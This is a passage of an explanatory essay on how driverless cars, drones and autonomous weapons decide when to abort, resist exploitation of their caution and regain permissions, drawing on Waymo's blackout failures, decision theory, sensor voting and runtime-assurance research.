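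The damage also depends on where a machine waits. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, told Markey that if nobody answers a truck's request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. Waiting at the roadside delays the truck but does not hold up ambulances. Smith argues that a car that just pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, has not reached a safe state and arguably should not count as highly automated.

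A vehicle may find no free space to pull over in a crowded city, and a drone that waits in the air uses up its battery. Waiting somewhere safe protects other people while the supervisors catch up, but the delivery or trip is still stalled, so an attacker who only wants to stop the service succeeds. Reducing or grouping the requests does more to prevent the backlog, and a company that relies on people for difficult cases probably needs to do this as well as provide safe places to wait.

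### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main change lets its staff mark a region as without power, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of confirmations they need to request. The company has also added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dead traffic lights, so it can respond earlier. The filing gives no results for either measure from a later outage.

Waymo apologised for the disruption at a hearing before a committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors on 2 March 2026. SFCTA reports that the company had also adjusted its driving software, increased training for the people who answer its emergency hotline and set up a system for ranking problems by urgency. These steps deal with several of the failures of 20 December, including the second queue on the telephone.

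The alert will help only if Waymo acts on it. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the company should have suspended its service as soon as the trouble started, according to Tech Newsday's *Waymo suspends San Francisco robotaxi service after power outage*. He also asks what would have happened in an earthquake, when thousands of robotaxis might block the roads. An early suspension would have kept more cars out of the dark area, but suspending service at every sudden rise in requests would make mission denial easier.

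San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, asks state regulators to require robotaxi companies to prepare emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, consult the city about them and test them in joint exercises. It also wants to know how long each stoppage lasted and where it happened. Waymo told the regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the current rulemaking needed to address.

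The company declined to tell the March hearing how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, what its ratio of remote operators to vehicles was or when it would increase its capacity to respond. The figures of 70 agents and 3,000 vehicles give only a worldwide average, not the number of agents available when one city has a crisis. Markey's office found that all seven companies it questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often remote staff help their vehicles, and that no federal standards govern this work.

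Meanwhile, Waymo's fleet has grown to more than 4,000 cars in 15 cities, according to GSMinfo's summary of a Fast Company investigation. San Francisco's bus drivers have recorded over 100 problems with the cars, and the mayor's office thinks they work well in ordinary conditions but fail in unusual ones.

Waymo argues that publishing its staffing ratios and fallback procedures would help competitors and create a national security risk. An attacker who knew how many agents were available and how long each request took to handle could work out how many requests would overload them. But the city's emergency planners need the same numbers to estimate how long an ambulance might have to wait, and Waymo could share them with the planners in confidence.

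## Weighing a stop signal that may be false

A robotaxi company deciding whether to suspend its service has to consider, like anyone who designs an abort rule, that the stop signal may be false. The sensible response depends on how likely that is and on how much harm would result from obeying a false signal or ignoring a real one.

### The expected-cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real once the signal has arrived, *M* the cost of losing the mission, and *H* the additional cost of the harm if the system continues into a real hazard. Aborting costs *M* whether or not there is a hazard. Continuing costs nothing if the signal is false and *M* + *H* if it is true, assuming that the hazard would end the mission as well. Aborting is therefore cheaper when *M* < *p*(*M* + *H*), which rearranges to:

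*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) > *M* ÷ *H*

In words, the system should abort when the odds of a real hazard exceed the loss from giving up the mission divided by the loss from the harm. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the same rule to alerts about break-ins on computer networks, but writes it as a minimum probability, *M* ÷ (*M* + *H*). If the harm is 100 times as bad as losing the mission, that minimum is just under 1 per cent, so aborting can be right even when the signal is probably false. *Intrusion Detection Using Cost-Sensitive Classification* (2008) makes the general point that when one kind of mistake is far worse than the other, the best decision is the one with the lowest expected loss, even if it is wrong more often.

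The probability *p* depends on how rare the hazard is as well as on how good the sensor is. Suppose that a real hazard occurs in 1 of every 1,000 missions, that the sensor detects it 99 per cent of the time, and that it also gives a false signal in 1 per cent of missions without a hazard. Then suppose that an attacker raises the rate of false signals to 50 per cent. In 100,000 missions, the results are:

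| | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| True signals | 99 | 99 |
| False signals | 999 | 49,950 |
| Probability that a signal is true | About 9% | About 0.2% |
| Odds that a signal is true | 1 to 10 | 1 to 505 |
| Decision if harm costs 100 times the mission | Abort | Continue |
| Decision if harm costs 1,000 times the mission | Abort | Abort |

A sensor that detects 99 per cent of hazards can still be right in only 9 per cent of its alarms when hazards are rare. Many people would expect a much higher figure because they overlook that rarity, an error called the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that the same problem makes intrusion detection difficult, because when real attacks are rare, even a small false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than true ones. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that researchers still lack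 a clear idea of how low the false-alarm rate has to be.

### What the attacker gains either way

If harm is 1,000 times as bad as losing a mission, the operator keeps aborting and loses about half of all missions. The attacker has achieved mission denial, even though aborting is still the operator's better choice. At that ratio, a flight without any alarm would barely be worth making, since one hazard per 1,000 missions would cancel the value of all of them.

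If harm is 100 times as bad as a lost mission, the operator does better to ignore the signal. Every mission with a signal then goes ahead, including the 99 in which the signal was true. The operator's total loss, counted in lost missions, rises from about 1,200 to about 10,100. Obeying every signal would have raised it to about 50,000, so ignoring them is again the right choice, though the losses are still heavy. The safety sensor still detects everything it did before, but the attacker has in effect disabled it by giving the operator reason to ignore it.

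With the lower harm, the decision changes from obeying the stop signal to ignoring it when false signals reach about 10 per cent of hazard-free missions. An attacker who knows this threshold can stay just below it and stop about a tenth of those missions, or exceed it and cause real alarms to be ignored.

The danger of ignoring a genuine stop signal mainly concerns important missions, such as urgent medical deliveries or military operations. Delivering a parcel matters so little compared with avoiding a serious injury that almost no rate of false signals would justify flying on, so a parcel company is more exposed to mission denial.

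The operator has to estimate the false-signal rate from experience. A rise from 1 signal in 100 missions to 1 in 2 would be obvious, but a storm could make real hazards more common at the same time, so the operator should investigate some of the signals before deciding that they are false. An attacker who strikes only once, against one valuable mission, does not cause a noticeable rise in the rate. The system gives that signal the same 9 per cent chance of being true as any other, and aborts.

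*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* adds a safety margin by sending very uncertain alerts to a person even when they fall slightly below the threshold. The margin is sensible for ordinary mistakes, but an attacker could send many barely believable signals and create a backlog of alerts for people to review.

### Two votes out of three

A designer can reduce false signals without ignoring real ones by adding sensors and making them vote. Industrial plants do this with automatic shutdown systems, which Ye (2020) analyses in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*. The international standard for these systems requires designers to specify a maximum rate of false trips but gives no formula for calculating the rate. Ye finds that engineers often concentrate on missed hazards rather than false trips. Frequent false trips can reduce safety. Staff may bypass the protection,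 as airline pilots did with collision alerts in a simulator, and every restart is another chance for human error.

Adding equipment can reduce missed stops while increasing false ones. Ye gives the example of two safety valves in series in a pipeline. Either valve can stop the flow in an emergency, so the pair is less likely to fail when needed. But either can also close by mistake, which doubles the rate of false trips.

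Requiring two votes from three sensors improves both. If *f* is the probability that one sensor gives a false signal, and the sensors are independent, a false trip needs at least two false signals:

probability of a false trip = 3*f*²(1 − *f*) + *f*³

With *f* at 1 per cent, this comes to about 0.03 per cent. The first term covers the three ways in which exactly two sensors can be wrong, and the second covers all three being wrong. The system misses a hazard if at least two sensors fail to detect it, so if each misses it with probability *m*:

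probability of a missed hazard = 3*m*²(1 − *m*) + *m*³

A 1 per cent miss rate also falls to about 0.03 per cent. Other voting rules favour one kind of mistake over the other:

| Votes needed from three sensors | False trips | Missed hazards |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
| Two | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Three | 0.0001% | 2.97% |

In the general pattern Ye gives, a system that needs *k* votes from *n* sensors to trip will trip falsely only if at least *k* sensors are wrong, and will miss a hazard only if at least *n* − *k* + 1 are wrong.

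Voting also makes the signal more believable. In the earlier example without an attacker, the probability of a real hazard rises from 9 per cent after one sensor's signal to about 77 per cent after a two-out-of-three vote.

### One cause behind two votes

These figures depend on the sensors failing independently. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail for the same reason, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warn that such failures can undo the benefit of redundancy. Ye includes them in the formula for how often a two-out-of-three system trips falsely:

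false trips per hour = 6(1 − *β*)²*λ*²*T* + *βλ*

Here *λ* is the rate of false signals from one sensor, *T* is the average time to repair it, and *β* is the share of these failures that affect all the sensors at once. The first term describes two independent failures within one repair period. The second describes failures with a common cause and is usually much larger.

For example, suppose each of the three sensors gives 10 false signals per million hours, takes 100 hours to repair and has a *β* of 10 per cent. Independent failures then cause about 0.05 false trips per million hours, and common causes add one. The three sensors therefore reduce false trips roughly tenfold, whereas a calculation that assumed independence would give a reduction of more than 160-fold. *Spurious activation and operational integrity evaluation of redundant safety instrumented systems* also finds that common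 causes account for most false trips in sensors and in the controllers that combine their signals.

An attacker can create a common cause deliberately. Suppose the attacker again interferes in half of the hazard-free missions, but the system now has three sensors and needs two votes to stop. If the attacker can influence only one sensor, a false trip also requires an error in one of the other two, and the overall rate of false trips is about 1 per cent. If one action influences two sensors, the attacker controls the vote. The rate then returns to 50 per cent, and the probability that an alarm is real falls back to 0.2 per cent, as with a single sensor. An attacker who can silence two sensors can also hide a real hazard, because the remaining sensor cannot trigger a stop alone.

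Voting therefore defends well against interference with one sensor but hardly at all against interference with two. Past failure records don't help much in telling these cases apart, because two sensors that have never failed together by accident may still be open to the same attack. A designer has to work out what an attacker could reach with one action. For instance, two satellite receivers on the same drone give two votes, but a single spoofer may be able to fake both. The robots that treated varied spoken warnings from one source as corroboration made a similar mistake.

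### The game of chicken

Voting makes no difference when a pedestrian steps in front of a driverless car. The hazard is real, so *p* is close to 1 and the car has to stop, even if the pedestrian stepped out only because they knew it would stop.

Game theorists describe this situation with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. The one who swerves loses, but both do worst if neither swerves. A driver who is certain that the other will swerve has no reason to swerve.

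Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, applies the game of chicken to pedestrians and driverless cars. In a shorter account, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he explains that pedestrians now usually give way even where they have priority, because they have more to lose and a human driver may be drunk or distracted. They can rely on a driverless car to notice them and obey the law, so they can cross whenever it has room to brake, and cyclists can ride in front of it. He expects this to slow driverless cars in dense city centres and lead some people to walk or cycle instead.

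The pedestrian's choice follows the same expected-cost rule as the abort. Let *w* be the cost of waiting for the car to pass and *U* the cost of being hit. Stepping out is worthwhile unless the probability that the car will not yield is greater than:

*w* ÷ (*w* + *U*)

If waiting takes ten seconds and the pedestrian would give up a million seconds to avoid being hit, about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being hit is enough to keep them on the pavement. Human drivers are easily unreliable enough to pose that risk. A car that always yields doesn't deter the pedestrian from stepping out, however much they fear a collision.

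The argument assumes that pedestrians can recognise a driverless car and trust it to stop. It is also based on incentives rather than observed behaviour. Many pedestrians may wait out of habit or politeness, or because they do not trust the car.

### Whether people exploit cooperative machines

Later experiments somewhat support the idea that people are less considerate towards machines. In *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), 204 people played chicken once for small sums of money, against either another person or an AI agent. Each player chose to cooperate or push ahead without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperated, each received 70 points. If only one pushed ahead, that player received 100 and the other 20. If both pushed ahead, neither received anything. Pushing ahead therefore earns more on average if the other player is more than 40 per cent likely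 to cooperate.

Participants cooperated with another person in 69 per cent of cases and with the AI agent in 56 per cent. About as many predicted that the AI agent would cooperate (70 per cent) as predicted that a person would (67 per cent). The gap in cooperation was larger in a game where the second player already knew that the first had cooperated. In that game, 75 per cent returned a person's cooperation, but only 34 per cent returned the AI agent's.

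Karpus and colleagues also tested whether people simply wanted to beat the machine. In a game where refusing to cooperate would put participants ahead of the AI agent but cost them money, they cooperated with it about as often as with a person. This suggests that they wanted the money and had fewer scruples about taking it from a machine than from a person.

The effect may not be universal. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games, though not chicken, with 600 people in Japan. In the game where the second player knew the first had cooperated, 56 per cent of participants returned an AI agent's cooperation and 66 per cent returned a person's, a difference that was not statistically significant. On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited the AI agent rated their guilt at 2.5 on average in Japan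 and 0.7 in the United States. People in San Francisco might therefore be more likely than people in Tokyo to exploit a car that always yields, although anonymous games for small sums are weak evidence about behaviour in traffic.

Being less accommodating may help. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people cooperated with fair AI agents about as much as with other people, but less with agents that always cooperated. The players in that experiment exchanged messages before each decision, which a pedestrian and a car can hardly do.

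Real driverless cars do not always yield, according to Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (2024), which summarises a Washington Post article. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Waymo's product director Chris Ludwick said that the company was trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" and that this had been necessary. One pedestrian told the newspaper that a Waymo car began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front. Waymo's change fits the prediction that a very cautious car will struggle in city traffic, but it does not prove that pedestrians were exploiting the cars.

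### A car that might not stop

If predictable yielding is the weakness, the obvious remedy is a car that sometimes refuses to yield. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) analyses this with a model called Sequential Chicken. A car and a pedestrian approach the same crossing point in a series of turns. On each turn, both simultaneously choose whether to move one space or two. Moving slowly takes longer but lets the other pass first. If both reach the crossing point together, they crash and both incur a penalty.

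The solution works backwards from the crossing point. Each player becomes more likely to slow down as they get closer, and once only one has slowed down, the other goes first. But neither can be certain to yield, because the other could then safely push ahead. Fox and colleagues conclude that when position is the only signal, the best strategy for both must allow some chance of a collision.

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) reports the first test of the model with a real vehicle. Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings in front of a small self-driving car. The car's top speed was 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to take small steps so that they also moved slowly. The car used the model to choose between full and half speed, and a safety operator on board could stop it at once by releasing a handle.

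Pedestrians won 57 per cent of the encounters in which they and the car were on course to meet. They were more likely to yield as they got closer, and the model matched this pattern well until the last metre. But the best fit implied that pedestrians valued avoiding a "crash" at only three seconds of their time. Soni and Fox suggest that participants trusted the operator to stop the car, or were responding to the discomfort of a near miss rather than the danger of a collision. The low speed would also have made a collision fairly harmless.

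The operator made three emergency stops, and all three participants said afterwards that they had deliberately tested the operator and would have been less aggressive without the safety handle. Three cases are too few to estimate how common this is, but they are direct examples of people provoking an abort because they knew it would protect them. The experiment did not include a car that always yielded, so it cannot show how much faster the new strategy makes the journey.

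### Why the threat is hard to justify

To let the car play the game, Soni and Fox had to remove pedestrians from the camera data that its standard safety software used to avoid obstacles. They called this a severe risk and relied on the operator's handle to control it. A commercial car without an operator would not have that backup.

The necessary threat can be very small, but a large fleet would carry it out regularly. If cars were programmed not to yield in 1 of every 100,000 contested encounters, a fleet with 100,000 such encounters a day would do this about once a day. Most of the pedestrians involved would step back, but one who did not might be a child or someone who had not seen the car, and a threat cannot deter someone who is unaware of it. The manufacturer would then have to explain why it had programmed the car not to stop when it could have.

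A car designed to occasionally not stop when someone steps out would also be difficult to test. An examiner could no longer treat every failure to stop as a fault, and would need about a million contested encounters to see ten deliberate failures. The manufacturer couldn't keep the behaviour secret either, since it deters only people who know about it.

Soni and Fox propose a milder threat, in which the car comes uncomfortably close without touching anyone. But the formula for the pedestrian's choice shows that a milder penalty must be more frequent to deter people. If a near miss is as bad for the pedestrian as losing three seconds, and waiting takes ten, the car would have to yield less than a quarter of the time. The near misses would also frighten people who had done nothing wrong. Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans* reports that Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than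 modern cars with driver-assistance systems, and asks whether more assertive driving is compatible with that record.

Unpredictability is even less useful against false signals sent from a distance. A pedestrian who misjudges the car may get hurt, but someone who jams a drone loses little if it flies on, and can try again. The drone cannot distinguish false signals from real ones, so ignoring some at random also means ignoring some real hazards. In the example where harm is 1,000 times as bad as losing the mission and half the flights are under attack, ignoring one signal in ten would save about 5,000 missions, but the extra harm would be as bad as losing 9,900.

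There are safer ways to discourage exploitation. Millard-Ball mentions fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, though he also suggests giving more streets over to pedestrians. A car can move off promptly once the person is clear, which reduces the delay without threatening anyone. A drone could still respond to every credible hazard but vary its route home or the order in which it checks its sensors, to make attacks harder to prepare.

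## Reduced operation instead of a full abort, and rules for resuming

A false signal does less damage, and gains an attacker less, if the system gives up one function instead of the whole mission. In the expected-cost rule, this lowers *M*, the loss from responding. Suppose giving up a tenth of the mission's value protects a drone as well as a full abort would. The odds of a real hazard needed to justify the response then fall to a tenth of those needed for a full abort, so the drone can act on weaker warnings.

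To design such a degraded mode, engineers must work out which evidence each function needs. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, explained the principle for weapons in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy. He describes a system's "permission state" as the set of actions its software may carry out without fresh human input. When some evidence fails, the system should lose only the permissions that depended on it.

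### One drone, three failures

Suppose a surveillance drone is watching a flooded valley. It sends video to its operator, follows drifting boats with its camera and relays radio messages between rescue teams. It first loses the link to its operator, then its satellite position. Later the satellite signal returns, but the position it gives is 300 metres from the one estimated using the camera and motion sensors.

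| What has gone wrong | What the drone may still do | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| No link to the operator | Fly the approved route, record video, keep following a boat, relay messages | New tasks, live video, leaving the approved area |
| No satellite position either | Hover using its camera, record video, keep the boat in view, relay messages | Flying the route, reporting exact coordinates |
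| Satellite position contradicts the other sensors | Hover using its camera, record video, relay messages | Returning to the route, correcting its position by satellite |

The relay survives all three failures if its own radio channel still works. If the drone had flown home when it lost the link, the rescuers would have lost the relay too. But in the degraded mode, the camera may not be able to hold the drone in place over open water, and the battery will eventually force the drone to land.

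In the last row, two sensors agree with each other and contradict the satellite receiver. That is enough evidence to hover, where a mistake means some drift, but not to fly along a valley with power lines. Oktenli's earlier article for the Modern War Institute (June 2026) also ties permissions to the stakes. A weapon might reposition itself or collect sensor data without approval, but a person would need to authorise a strike that risks irreversible harm. The system can act, hand the decision to a human, hold or abort.

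Withdrawing the right permission requires knowing which sensor to distrust. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) argues that without a diagnosis of which sensors are under attack, a drone has to assume the worst about all of them. In its example, a recovery method without a diagnosis got an attacked drone back on course, but only after large deviations that added 15 seconds to the mission. A diagnosis helps much less when the attack affects all the sensors than when it affects only some.

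Recovery must keep a drone within its mission's limits as well as in the air. In two experiments in *SpecGuard* (2024), earlier recovery methods prevented a crash, but one drone left its permitted area after a satellite spoofing attack, and another dropped below its minimum altitude after an attack on its gyroscope. Leaving the permitted area may trigger a second abort rule.

More recent work has tried to keep the mission going. *ARMOR* (2025) trained a drone controller to withstand five kinds of physical attack, including satellite spoofing. The controller completed 88 per cent of its missions on average and did not crash, whereas an ordinary learned controller crashed in the spoofing example. This is a good safety result, but an attacker who only wanted to stop the mission would still have succeeded about one time in eight.

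### Getting a permission back

Oktenli focuses mainly on how a system regains a permission it correctly lost. His example is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles while it looks for a target. Its link drops, its satellite position becomes unreliable and smoke obscures its cameras, so it loses permission to attack. Then the link briefly returns, or a target track holds steady for a few seconds. If the software restores permission as soon as one reading improves, an enemy who controls the interference can influence when the weapon may fire.

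Oktenli therefore proposes that a weapon lose a permission as soon as a mandatory condition fails and regain it slowly. Regaining it requires valid evidence that lasts, corroboration from an independent source, fresh operator input or some combination of these. He does not give a standard waiting time, because a short-range defence facing a mass attack needs a different rule from a munition near civilians.

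New input from the operator could be the quickest of these, but the jamming that removed the permission may also block the operator's answer. As with sensor voting, independent evidence helps only if the same attack can't affect it.

Oktenli also wants to tie each permission to the evidence that justified it. Suppose an operator approves an attack on a lorry, but the weapon loses it behind a building and picks up a similar one on the other side. The track looks continuous, but the approval was for the first lorry. Under this rule, a change in the target track, sensor image, navigation solution or software version would cancel the approval.

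*Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026) proposes a similar check for autonomous software. Permission granted when a system makes a decision may no longer be valid when it acts, so the system must establish permission again at that point. If it can't, it halts and enters a recovery loop, resuming only once it can. This guards against out-of-date approvals, but an attacker who blocks the necessary evidence can keep the system in the loop.

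These proposals have had little testing on real machines. Oktenli's recovery software, described in *Cognitive Authority Recovery Architecture (CARA)* (2026), calculates a score between 0 and 1 from five kinds of evidence, among them sensor trust, operator confirmation and the time since the lockout began. The score determines which of four phases of re-entry the system is in. He has run more than 27,000 simulated trials but has yet to test the software with hardware in the loop. *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026), from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, also describes a separate layer that checks every action against fixed permissions, but it supports the idea with an imagined drone mission and no test results.

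### What slow recovery does to a jammer

In engineering, hysteresis is a rule that makes it harder to switch back than to switch. For example, a thermostat might turn the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20. With a single threshold of 19 degrees, it might turn the boiler on and off every few seconds. Oktenli calls the equivalent rapid switching in a weapon "permission flapping".

The timeline below compares two rules for a drone under on-off jamming, the method the Ukrainian unit near Kyiv described. Both rules withdraw a permission as soon as jamming begins. One restores it at the first clean signal, and the other only after the signal has been clean for 20 seconds without interruption.

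| Time | Signal | Permission if restored at once | Permission if restored after 20 clean seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 s | Jammed | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |
| 10–15 s | Clean | Restored | Withdrawn |
| 15–25 s | Jammed | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |
| 25–30 s | Clean | Restored | Withdrawn |
| 30–40 s | Jammed | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |
| 40–60 s | Clean | Restored | Withdrawn |
| After 60 s | Clean | Restored | Restored |

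Under the slow rule, the permission returns once instead of three times, which stops the flapping. But 30 seconds of jamming now removes the permission for 60 seconds.

An attacker who knows the slow rule can stop the permission from ever returning by jamming for one second in every 20. The gaps of 19 clean seconds are too short for recovery, although the jammer transmits just 5 per cent of the time. Under the fast rule, the same bursts would remove the permission for only 5 per cent of the time. Oktenli points out that intermittent interference can take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate. He uses this as an argument for slow recovery, but slow recovery can also reduce the resources an attacker needs to deny the permission.

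A designer could instead require any 20 of the last 30 seconds to be clean. The one-second bursts would then remove the permission only while they lasted. In the timeline, the permission would return in the first gap but not in the second. But it would also return immediately after a single short burst, just when Oktenli wants the system to be careful. That may be acceptable for flying a route but not for firing a weapon, so a drone could use different rules for different permissions.

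How quickly a system withdraws permissions and how quickly it restores them can be set separately. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) tested permission rules for software agents and found that recovery time changed with the settings that control how trust builds up again, but not with the threshold that controls the loss of trust.

### The sanctuary objection

One objection to withdrawing permissions under jamming is that the enemy could jam continuously to create an area where the weapon is never allowed to attack. Oktenli replies that leaving the permissions unchanged would not defeat the jamming, because the weapon would still lack reliable evidence but would be allowed to act without it. He recommends choosing before the mission a minimum set of useful functions for the weapon to keep. A weapon that may not attack could still navigate, track a target, relay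 data or move to a better position. It might also keep permission to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree.

This is convincing for a surveillance drone, which can do much of its job without the permissions it has lost, but less so for a munition meant to destroy a rocket launcher. If the weapon can track the launcher but may not fire, the launcher's crew are safe from it for as long as the jamming lasts, plus the recovery time. A one-second burst of jamming could protect a launcher that needs 15 seconds to fire and drive under cover, if the weapon then waits 20 seconds for permission to fire.

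The reply does establish that a sanctuary is no reason to let a weapon attack on bad evidence. Armed forces can shrink the sanctuary by giving the weapon evidence that jamming does not affect, or by having another system find and attack the jammer. Target lock, as used in Ukraine, removes the sanctuary created by jamming the link, but it also removes the operator's late veto.

### Correcting the machine near a limit

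A system can handle some hazards without giving up any function. With runtime assurance, a separate monitor checks each command from an autopilot or human pilot. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes how the monitor passes safe commands on unchanged and modifies or replaces unsafe ones. This is useful when the main controller is too complex for engineers to verify completely in advance.

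The monitor's next action determines how much of the mission can still be completed. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) describes two options for a satellite. The monitor can put the satellite into safe mode, with its solar panels towards the Sun, and have it contact the ground, which amounts to an abort. The monitor can instead switch to a simpler, trusted controller that completes the mission.

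A gentler design blends the two sets of commands. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested one on a modified F-16 fighter jet:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command

The backup manoeuvre was a level turn through 180 degrees. The system continually predicted how close the aircraft would come to a limit if it began this turn immediately, and calculated *λ* from that margin, *h*:

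*λ* = e^(−*βh*)

If *h* falls to zero or below, *λ* is 1 and the backup has full control. The constant *β* determines how early the system begins to intervene. For example, if *β* is 1, the backup has about 5 per cent of the control at a margin of 3, and 61 per cent at a margin of 0.5.

In September 2024, a pilot deliberately flew toward altitude limits and the edge of a closed area, and pulled harder on the stick than the system allowed. The system passed all 14 tests over five flights, except that the acceleration at times briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g. When the pilot turned away from a limit, he regained control without a waiting period.

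Quick recovery worked in these tests because the adversary controlled the commands but not the measurements, so the aircraft always had a trustworthy position. If an attacker had falsified that position, the system might have turned the jet away from a boundary that was not nearby. The tests therefore support runtime assurance against bad commands, but provide little evidence about whether it resists false measurements.

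The aircraft also showed mild flapping during the flights. While the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, it bounced up and down as control shifted between him and the backup. The system also began to intervene relatively far above the altitude floor. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bouncing by giving the backup more control near the limit, but they wanted to leave the pilot as much control as possible.

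### When the main controller takes over again

Designs that switch completely between controllers need an explicit rule for switching back. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a dwell time, the minimum time the backup controller must run so that the vehicle can stabilise. A more flexible version allows some quick switches as long as the average interval between switches is long enough.

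*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) looks at the safety margin instead of the clock. One of its two conditions for returning control is:

*h* ≥ *mη* |*ḣ*|

Here *h* is the margin, *ḣ* is how fast it is changing, *η* is the length of one control step and *m* is the number of steps for which the designer wants to avoid another switch. If the margin is changing by 5 metres per second, a designer who wants to avoid another switch for four seconds needs a margin of at least 20 metres. The other condition checks that the system will stay within its permitted states for the same time. According to the paper, a stricter rule that guarantees no early switch might leave the backup in control for longer than desired.

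A longer dwell time or a larger required margin before resuming prevents rapid switching, but keeps the vehicle in its slower or simpler mode for longer after every disturbance. An attacker who can repeatedly push the vehicle towards its limit could exploit either rule to keep it there.

### Drones with a deliberately pessimistic view

Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, simulated the effects of false position data. Each run involved about 65 delivery drones, modelled on Amazon's MK30, which avoided one another by changing speed. An adversary distorted their satellite-derived positions and speeds so that dangerous encounters looked safe. A near-collision was defined as two drones coming within 100 metres of each other.

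The study compared two filters that each calculated the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the distorted data. One overrode the drone's learned controller when the controller's chosen action looked unsafe. The other gave the controller this worst-case situation as input and let it choose. Overriding made no measurable difference to safety. At its most cautious setting, it changed almost every decision when the signal was nearly clean, without preventing near-collisions.

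The pessimistic picture worked much better. At a moderate setting, it cut near-collisions from an average of 0.24 to 0.02 per simulation run. Zongo and Wei think this is because the controller had learned to plan several steps ahead, and the override, which checked only one step ahead, disrupted those plans.

When the satellite signal was clean, however, the pessimistic picture raised near-collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per run. The exact ratio is uncertain because these rates represent only about two and eight near-collisions in 100 runs each. Still, the increase is a reason not to leave a degraded mode on permanently and to choose carefully when to end it. Zongo and Wei acknowledge that the filter makes drones slow down earlier and more often, and that they did not measure the delay. An attacker who wants to delay deliveries might therefore benefit even when the filter prevents every collision.

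### Fallback manoeuvres in driverless cars

A driverless car that can no longer drive safely may stop in its lane or pull over. This fallback manoeuvre resembles a satellite's safe mode, since it protects people but interrupts the trip, often until somebody helps. A runtime filter that only adjusts the steering or speed can let the trip continue, but it needs a reliable view of the road, which a car with failing sensors may lack.

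A series of adjustments that are each safe can still prevent a vehicle from completing its trip. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), earlier filters mainly check for collisions, road boundaries and whether a fallback manoeuvre remains possible. The paper adds a check on whether a command would still let the vehicle reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. If the budget is battery charge, for example, the check could reject a detour around a suspected obstacle that would leave too little charge to finish the journey. The car could then wait for a better view. This would make it harder for an attacker to drain the battery with false obstacles, though the attacker would still delay the car.

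### Testing for abuse

A test that counts only collisions will favour a machine that stops too often. To find out whether somebody can exploit its caution, the operator needs a red team, a group that plays the attacker, with the specific task of stopping the mission without causing a crash. The results below are invented, for two drones that each flew 100 missions with a real hazard and 100 under attack without one:

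| Measure | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided in missions with a real hazard | 99 | 98 |
| Real hazards missed | 1 | 2 |
| Aborts caused by the red team | 80 | 15 |
| Typical time to resume after interference ends | 40 minutes | 30 seconds |

Drone A looks slightly better if collisions are all that matter. But if a real hazard occurs in 1 of every 1,000 missions and an attacker interferes with half of the rest, then in 100,000 missions drone A would have about one fewer accident than drone B and lose about 32,500 more missions to induced aborts. Drone A would be the better choice only if an accident were worse than losing all those missions, as it might be for a parcel service.

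Testers should also record how much operating time the system loses per second of interference. In the jamming timeline, this ratio is 1 for the fast rule and 2 for the slow one, but one-second bursts every 20 seconds raise it to 20 for the slow rule. A red team that tried only continuous jamming would miss this weakness.

Oktenli wants red teams to plot the system's permissions throughout an attack. They would check whether permissions shrink when they should, whether short clean intervals restore them too early, and whether old evidence survives a software update. These tests are useful for catching premature recovery, but a system that never restored permissions would also pass them. The red team should therefore also measure how long it can keep the system from regaining a permission.

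The main US rules for such tests are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers military systems that are autonomous or use AI. Live-fire testing must include techniques for countering AI, such as feeding a system corrupted data or inputs designed to deceive it. Testers must combine real systems with simulation to explore failures and degraded states. They must evaluate how often a system performs its tasks correctly, how quickly it responds and whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour. They must also support ways to disengage a fielded system or return it to a safer mode.

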